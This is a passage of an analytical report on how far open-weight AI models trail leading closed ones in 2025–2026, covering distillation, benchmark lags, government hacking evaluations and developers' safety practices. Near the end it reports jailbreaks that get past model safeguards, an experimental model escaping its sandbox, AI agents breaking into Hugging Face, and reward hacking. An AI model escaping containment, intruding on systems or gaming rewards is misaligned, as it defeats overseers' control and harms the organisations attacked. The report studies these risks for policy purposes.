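The Reuters review of Chinese documents, which AsiaOne carried in November 2026, is better evidence than either side's statements because in much of it researchers describe their own work. Besides the Shanghai project that used o1's answers, AsiaOne describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In another paper, from February 2026, researchers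 at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem, then trained a smaller model on the plans. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

Chinese companies have since written software to automate the process, and specialist workers now prepare the data. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to Chinese teams because they can train again and again on an answer that an American model gives once. The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though its documents contain no instruction to distil American models. When American officials complained at meetings in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended the technique as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made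 no firm commitments.

The papers show that distillation from American models is common and fairly open. But most of them concern small models built for specific tasks, so they provide less evidence about flagships such as K3. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

scaling01 looked for the effect of distillation on the flagships in their test results. On one popular index, leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation might be the reason. But a follower can also see which directions have already paid off, and can train for the skills that public benchmarks measure. Looking only at the two fastest-rising Chinese companies also picks out the ones whose gambles succeeded.

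The US government seems to overstate the role of distillation when it calls it the main reason for China's progress. A several-fold saving in compute is large, but engineering, better methods and more chips would still have to close much of a tenfold gap.

Developers who can no longer distil one firm's models may simply switch to another's. After Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on distillation, Chinese developers rushed to distil Google's newest models instead, according to people with direct knowledge cited in The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

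### Do smaller developers iterate faster?

Release dates from the first seven months of 2026 are evidence against another common explanation for the followers' progress, that small companies are nimble and release new models more quickly. MiniMax's alleged change of target within a day is an example of the speed people have in mind. The release dates for Anthropic and OpenAI come from scaling01's article, and some are calculated from the intervals it gives.

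| Developer | Main releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview (7 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June) | about 32 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex (early February), GPT-5.4 (early March), GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July) | about 51 days |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (late January), K2.6, K3 (16 July) | about 85 days |

DeepSeek took even longer between generations. It released V3 in December 2024 and V4 in 2026, with R1 and several updates in between.

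Releases are a poor measure of progress, since a company can give a new number to a small improvement or get several products out of one big training run. scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, which would help explain why Anthropic could launch it so soon. The gap between releases also doesn't show how long a model took to make. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch.

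The rate of improvement is a better test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on it (18 without Mythos Preview), Z.AI 16, OpenAI 14 and Moonshot just under 14. Each trend is based on only a handful of models, and the scores for Mythos Preview and K3 were estimates. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to coding and tool use, Moonshot was improving faster than Anthropic.

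Compute evidently doesn't guarantee speed, since Google has as much as anyone and was behind the leading Chinese developers on that second index in July. But the followers released models less often than Anthropic and OpenAI, and on the broader index only Z.AI was improving faster than at least one of those two. A company with more compute can run more experiments at once and start training its next model before releasing the last, which probably matters more than how quickly a small team can make decisions.

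## 2025 and 2026: how many months the followers are behind

Estimates of the followers' lag in 2025 and 2026 range from about two months to ten, and much of that spread comes from differences in method. Nearly all compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, but followers with closed models can be nearer to the front. In scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Meta's closed model Muse Spark, released that April, was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

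### Months and points

A follower's lag is the number of months between its release and the date when a leading model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored just below that, at 150.0, in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed Kimi's score on 18 November 2025 with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind.

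The gap can also be measured in index points instead of months. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model on the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, which was 6.1 points higher. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and widened the gap to almost 8 points, although the lag had grown by only three days.

Dividing the gap in points by the pace of progress should give the lag in time. Leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. From January to May 2026 the gap averaged 8 points, or nearly seven months at that pace. But when Epoch AI compared release dates over the same period, it found an average lag of four months.

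Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI counts near ties. Every score on the index has a margin of error, so Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as matching an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model can therefore be slightly worse and still count as matching. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

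Kimi K2.6's estimated lag depends on whether Gemini 3 Pro's 1.9-point lead over it is within the margin of error. If it is, the lag is counted from the release of the first clearly better model. If that model was Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the lag falls from five months to two and a half.

The remaining month or so probably arises because leading models advance in jumps. Suppose a follower catches up and the leader then releases a model that scores four points higher. The follower is immediately more than three months behind according to the conversion, but its lag that day is zero when measured by release dates.

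Six months is the better estimate of how long ago a leader first performed this well. Four months is the more cautious figure for anyone preparing for a capability to spread, since some near ties are real ties. Both figures measure how long followers took to reach levels they have now reached. Followers could take more or less time to match what only a leader can do so far.

### Estimates of general ability

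In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged about three months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini. The May 2026 estimate of four months is weak evidence that the gap had widened, because it came from a slightly different calculation and falls well inside the earlier interval.

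Open models lag further behind closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions the testers don't publish. The lag can be measured as the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so, with scores taken in steps of 5%. Measured this way on 17 benchmarks in 2026, the lag was four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. On both sets, it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

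The figures from private tests may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese open models on another company's servers to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower the models' scores. Some of the private tests are also not entirely private. OpenAI has had access to one, FrontierMath, which could have raised the closed models' scores.

A single private test had supported the same conclusion a year earlier. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on *WeirdML*, which sets models unusual machine-learning problems. Eleven months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, no open model had caught up with that advance.

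The trend looks different on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag on that index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. V3 came out less than a month before R1, so whether the gap has since narrowed or widened depends partly on which of the two models is used as the starting point.

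Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the closed leader can handle tasks

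2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

times as long. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

In July 2026 some observers concluded from Kimi K3 that the gap had shrunk. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, thought it had fallen from a disputed 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5 months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest general estimate, dated 3 December 2026. It uses a version of the Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models across several years. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the release of the first public closed model to score as high until the day the open model's weights became public.

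| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. The figure of "about three months" comes from this 93-day lag. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was about six months behind, so most of the pressure on the leaders from open weights was coming from China.

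Kimi K3.1 Pro looked even closer to the leading models on the company's main index. Willison reports that it scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53.

### The UK institute's hacking tests

The lag in the capability that matters can be longer or shorter than the lag on a general index. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison of open and closed models at hacking. It tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models it considered likely to be the best at hacking when they came out.

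The first part had 70 narrow tasks in skills such as finding security holes, taking programs apart to see how they work, and breaking codes. Eighteen were suitable for someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

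The second part was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who has already got into the network must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
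| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

GLM-5.2 kept up with the four-month-old models at every level of difficulty, including the expert tasks. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, places V4-Pro slightly lower than the table does, between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

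In the network simulation, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It then matched Opus 4.6's progress up to step 11 and stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The institute also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. AISI's internal tests had earlier found lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It is believable that the lag has shortened, but the new range is based on two models and overlaps with the old one between six and seven months.

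The open models were cheaper to run. A network attempt that used the full 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed. Refusals had little effect on the tests.

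The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and attackers faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Most important, the comparison includes no closed models from after February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. The four-month result doesn't show that open models would match those jumps in four months.

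### Kimi K3

The next open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 23 July 2026, before Moonshot released the model's weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early evaluation of it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University.

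ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent security holes in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. A model gets a hole and must build an attack that exploits it. It earns credit for each stage, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker likes, which amounts to taking over the target. The table also includes the American average on ExploitBench from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

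| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Holes exploited all the way | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leaders. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four public closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded six and seven times out of ten.

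One success in ten is a very rough measure, but it matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, seven attempts give a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts on a real network could alert the defenders, whereas in the simulation they only use up tokens. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, provided somebody directs it and gives it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

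The evaluation does not give a lag in months. It was also narrow, because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. The institutes tested the American models with the outer safeguards switched off, so they compared K3 with the most those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

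The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why K3 did so much better on general tests than on hacking tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of that skill. The gap in scores is consistent with the American accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude, but it could be explained just as well by Moonshot concentrating on ordinary programming because customers pay for it.

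In October 2026 Lee and Barry built a version of Epoch AI's index for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, they reported that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on the index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI answered the question about the spring's jumps in December. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither completed the hardest of AISI's networks. Anthropic's model dates from June and Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the level of hacking ability that anyone could download had risen.

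### Why the estimates disagree

Developers can train for a public benchmark, either on purpose or because its questions end up in the training data. The best example of an unpublished benchmark is PortBench, which CAISI wrote and used in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Models must rewrite a working program in another programming language. The table shows each model's percentage score.

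| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both released within the previous two months. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which puts it six months behind.

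Secrecy is only part of the explanation. Every model scores close to 100% on the mathematics test, so it cannot reveal a gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns for a similar reason against judging models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark is a product of its time. ExploitBench is public, yet GLM-5.2 scored only about half as much on it as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did in the same assessment. Difficult tests seem to reveal a gap whether or not developers can see the questions.

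The lag is also longer on long tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and nearly seven on the network attack, where one failed step ends the attempt. The lag may also be longer on unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a test in which models work from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and open models trailed by about seven months on it. The exception is Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months, which is based on task length.

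Weak elicitation, or failing to get the best performance out of a model, also makes the lag look longer than it is. For example, a prompt supplied by Z.AI raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5–10%. CAISI guarded against such mistakes by first reproducing some of Z.AI's published scores. Users also keep finding better ways to run a model after its release. But errors of this size could not account for the gap between scores of 32% and 76%.

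By contrast, because of unreleased models, every published figure understates how far followers are behind what the leading firms have in-house. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI gives the same warning about its index. Anthropic's staff, for instance, were using a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch.

The longer estimates seem more relevant to dangerous capabilities. Breaking into a network is a long task, unlike answering exam questions, and the hacking tests, which measure it most directly, mostly show a lag of five to seven months. The three-month figure fairly describes how open models compare on popular benchmarks, and perhaps in everyday work. No comparable series of estimates exists for biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other capabilities.

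### If AI speeds up the leaders' research

These lags depend on leaders and followers improving at similar rates. In November 2026 METR published evidence that one leader had accelerated. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data on benchmark scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

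Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's improvement of its models, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR guessed that AI doing research work accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that guess substantially uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

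When a leader is pulling away, measuring the lag by how long ago it passed the follower's current level understates how long its newest capabilities will take to spread. Suppose a follower is four months behind and both sides gain 14 points a year, and then the leader doubles its speed while the follower keeps its old pace. A year later, the follower will be at a level the leader passed eight months before, so a tester would report that the lag had doubled. But the follower will need another 16 months to reach the level the leader has reached by then.

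If the follower also doubles its speed, the new lag settles at two months, although the gap in points stays the same. Followers can use AI in their own research, including open-weight models and whatever the leaders sell. They would still have less compute for experiments, and they could use the strongest automated researchers only after the leaders release them. METR's figures leave some doubt about how far Anthropic has pulled ahead of other developers. With models from all developers included, the acceleration was 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which could explain the difference.

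METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. The removal makes METR's conclusion harder for outsiders to check, and it suggests that Anthropic thinks some of its methods would still help competitors if they got out.

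The published lags had not clearly widened by December 2026. The best open-weight model was three months behind on Raschka's measure and about five months behind on AISI's networks. These comparisons cover only released models, so if a leading company were extending its lead with unreleased models, the comparisons would not show it until those models came out.

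## 2024 to 2026: how safety practice differs between developers

A lag of a few months would matter less if followers took the same precautions as leaders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from the US, China, the Middle East and Europe promised to take some precautions by agreeing to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists as signatories both leaders, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and followers, including the French developer Mistral and Zhipu, better known outside China as Z.ai. Four more companies joined later.

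According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies pledged not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy stating which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

### Who published a framework

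By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six that had not: the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, as well as Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework from Z.ai, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

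Some companies that have never led the field published the safety frameworks they had promised, including Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese developers whose open-weight models come closest to the frontier are not among the companies that published one.

A framework can also leave out a lot. The table shows what METR found in the 12.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies whose frameworks lack it |
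|---|---|---|
| Capability levels that trigger stronger protection | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Protection of the weights against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

### How firm the promises are

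A company can include all five elements and still commit itself to very little. In a study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers' risk management, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much companies commit to. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, judging how serious they are, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A company scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard, and wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

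Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on each criterion would get 51%, so most companies could improve a good deal just by copying their competitors.

Anthropic got full marks on testing frequency for committing to repeat its evaluations at fixed intervals and after set increases in compute. Naver got 90% for promising a test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

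These scores rate written frameworks, which may differ from what companies do. xAI's framework commits it to sharing evaluation results, yet the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company may also be more careful in private than it says in public. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection, but it is a reason to give that ranking little weight.

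### Who tests and who reports

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also tries to rate conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey of the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and those for three of the six areas, with the SaferAI scores for comparison.

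| Company | Overall score and grade | Testing for dangers | Current harms | Sharing information | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | B- | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | B- | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | D+ | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D | No framework |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D | No framework |
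| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | D- | No framework |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D- | No framework |

The top three developers average 2.3 and the other six about 0.75. The difference is particularly clear in testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test versions of their models that do not refuse requests, bring in outside testers, and pay people who report weaknesses. At Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the reviewers found little or nothing to assess.

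The pattern is less clear in the column on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, how well safeguards resist attack, known incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba did better there than Meta and xAI. Nationality is not much of a guide either, since one American, one Chinese and one European company failed overall.

These grades are an imperfect measure of safety practice. The Future of Life Institute accepts that a company's silence can look like carelessness, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey. Some indicators reward agreement as much as care, such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence or completed the institute's own survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. The institute could not judge how well companies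 protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. The index also omits Moonshot and MiniMax, two of the most important followers.

The ratings also differ. SaferAI rated Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework is more explicit about how a model could cause a catastrophe, while Google's leaves more to the company's discretion. Google scores well above Meta in ratings that count research and model cards.

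Even so, the followers' low grades for testing are hard to excuse. By mid-2026 Z.ai's models were only months behind in hacking, so the company can't justify less testing by saying its models are weaker. Lack of money is a better excuse, since serious testing is expensive and Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. But it would be inexpensive for the company to write down what it will test for and publish what it finds.

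Even the leaders, graded C+, had gaps in their safety testing. The reviewers found that no company had run controlled trials of how much its rated flagship model helps people do harm, and that hardly any had had their evaluations independently reviewed. OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Testing completed that late cannot prevent harm from the earlier internal use.

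### GLM-5.2 against Claude Opus 4.7

In a more direct comparison in 2026, SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tasks in offensive hacking and "dual-use" biology, which could serve medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Z.ai published no safety framework for the model and did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

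SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking and biology. But Opus 4.7 did not complete the hacking benchmark, so the evaluation is better evidence of a difference in refusals than of the exact difference in ability. The number of refusals also does not measure harm, because a model may answer a biology question without giving a novice enough help to succeed, and a determined attacker may get past a refusal.

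Blanket refusals block people who defend networks as well as attackers. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, pointing out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos thinks the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. Papadatos seems right about the timing, since an attacker needs only the free model, while a hospital also needs staff, money and permission before it can use one.

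Z.ai was visibly more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The institute had stopped collecting evidence for its index in June, so Z.ai got no credit for this.

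Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's controls between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they chose the tests, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. The result for GLM-5.3 is easier to believe because SaferAI had found no refusals in GLM-5.2, and government testers had met little resistance from Chinese open-weight models.

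Z.ai's delay therefore counts in its favour, mainly because it gave time to find out what the model could do and to warn others. It did much less for the safeguards, and two more weeks might not have helped, since users can remove safeguards after downloading the model.

### Safety work in China

Chinese companies do some safety work despite their low grades. The index's reviewers credited Z.ai with some procedures for responding to incidents and some protection against threats from models used inside the company. They praised Alibaba for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to act against instructions or intentions, and thought it responded properly when one of its models acted as an agent without permission. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also studied "reward hacking" in GLM-5.3 and tried to prevent it. Reward hacking is when a model in training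 finds a loophole that earns the reward without solving the problem.

Some of the most thorough testing comes from a research institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published the laboratory's updated assessment of five kinds of frontier risk, including hacking, persuasion and strategic deception. An earlier round also covered biological and chemical dangers and proposed "yellow lines" and "red lines" as warning levels, similar to the capability thresholds in Western frameworks. This work shows that the expertise exists in China, but it does not oblige DeepSeek or Moonshot to use that expertise before they release a model.

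According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford University told reporters that Chinese AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing "human control" over AI.

This makes the Chinese companies difficult to grade fairly. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese law so that they would not just expect American-style voluntary policies. The reviewers still said that a company leaving the gravest risks to government guidance showed "complete passivity". That criticism would be too harsh if the government had given guidance on those risks. But if Webster is right that the rules mostly address other risks, a company can obey all of them without ever checking whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

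In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that researchers saw Beijing weighing the security risks of open weights against its innovation strategy. Some analysts thought regulation might soon change because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up so fast.

### Weak spots at the large firms

The nonprofit FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows that the large firms' closed models are not all hard to misuse, so safety practice does not simply divide careful leaders from careless followers. In July 2026 its researchers tested four closed models with the same attacks, looking for "universal jailbreaks", which they defined as reusable methods that get harmful answers to more than three-quarters of the requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

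They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost an attacker more than $14,000. They found one for each of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 per model. The researchers call this a minimum test, since they did not try every attack and skilled attackers would do better. They also say other developers already use defences against every weakness found in the tests.

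Google's result is harder to reconcile with the index, which ranks Google DeepMind third and gives it the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's model did far worse than theirs. A company can evaluate a model well but protect it badly. Google and xAI can still repair their safeguards because both models are closed.

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, one of the best-rated companies, broke into Hugging Face, the company through which many developers distribute open-weight models. This was worse than a weak filter. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which had refused nothing in SaferAI's test, to help defend itself.

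The incident was a failure in how a leading developer controlled its own agents. Like the attack by Alder's employee in the earlier example, it did not depend on a follower or on downloaded weights. One incident can't show that OpenAI is less careful than Z.ai, or that open weights do more good than harm.

FAR.AI mentions in the same month that an unnamed leading laboratory publicly disclosed that an experimental model had combined several exploits to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The laboratory deserves credit for disclosing that its sandbox had failed.

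### When the problem is honesty

Two disputes in late 2026 concern what leading firms tell outsiders about their own models. In a November review, METR said that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which sets out the dangers of the company's models and how it deals with them, had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. Readers who relied on the report would have thought there was more time to prepare than there was.

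METR's criticism does not prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since the speed of research is hard to measure and METR's own estimate had a wide range. But readers had no way to check the August report from its text alone, and outsiders could discover the problem only because Anthropic let METR examine internal data.

The other dispute is over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which it announced on 9 October 2026 and attributed to a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.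 Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The researchers may have shared something they should have kept private, and OpenAI may also have frightened their colleagues into silence. If staff become afraid to talk to evaluators, outsiders will learn less about OpenAI's models even if its published policies stay the same.

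As with Alder's honesty and Birch's carelessness, the problems here are separate. Outside audits and protection for staff who speak up could help with both disputes but would not strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards, and better safeguards on GLM-5.3 would not have corrected Anthropic's August report.

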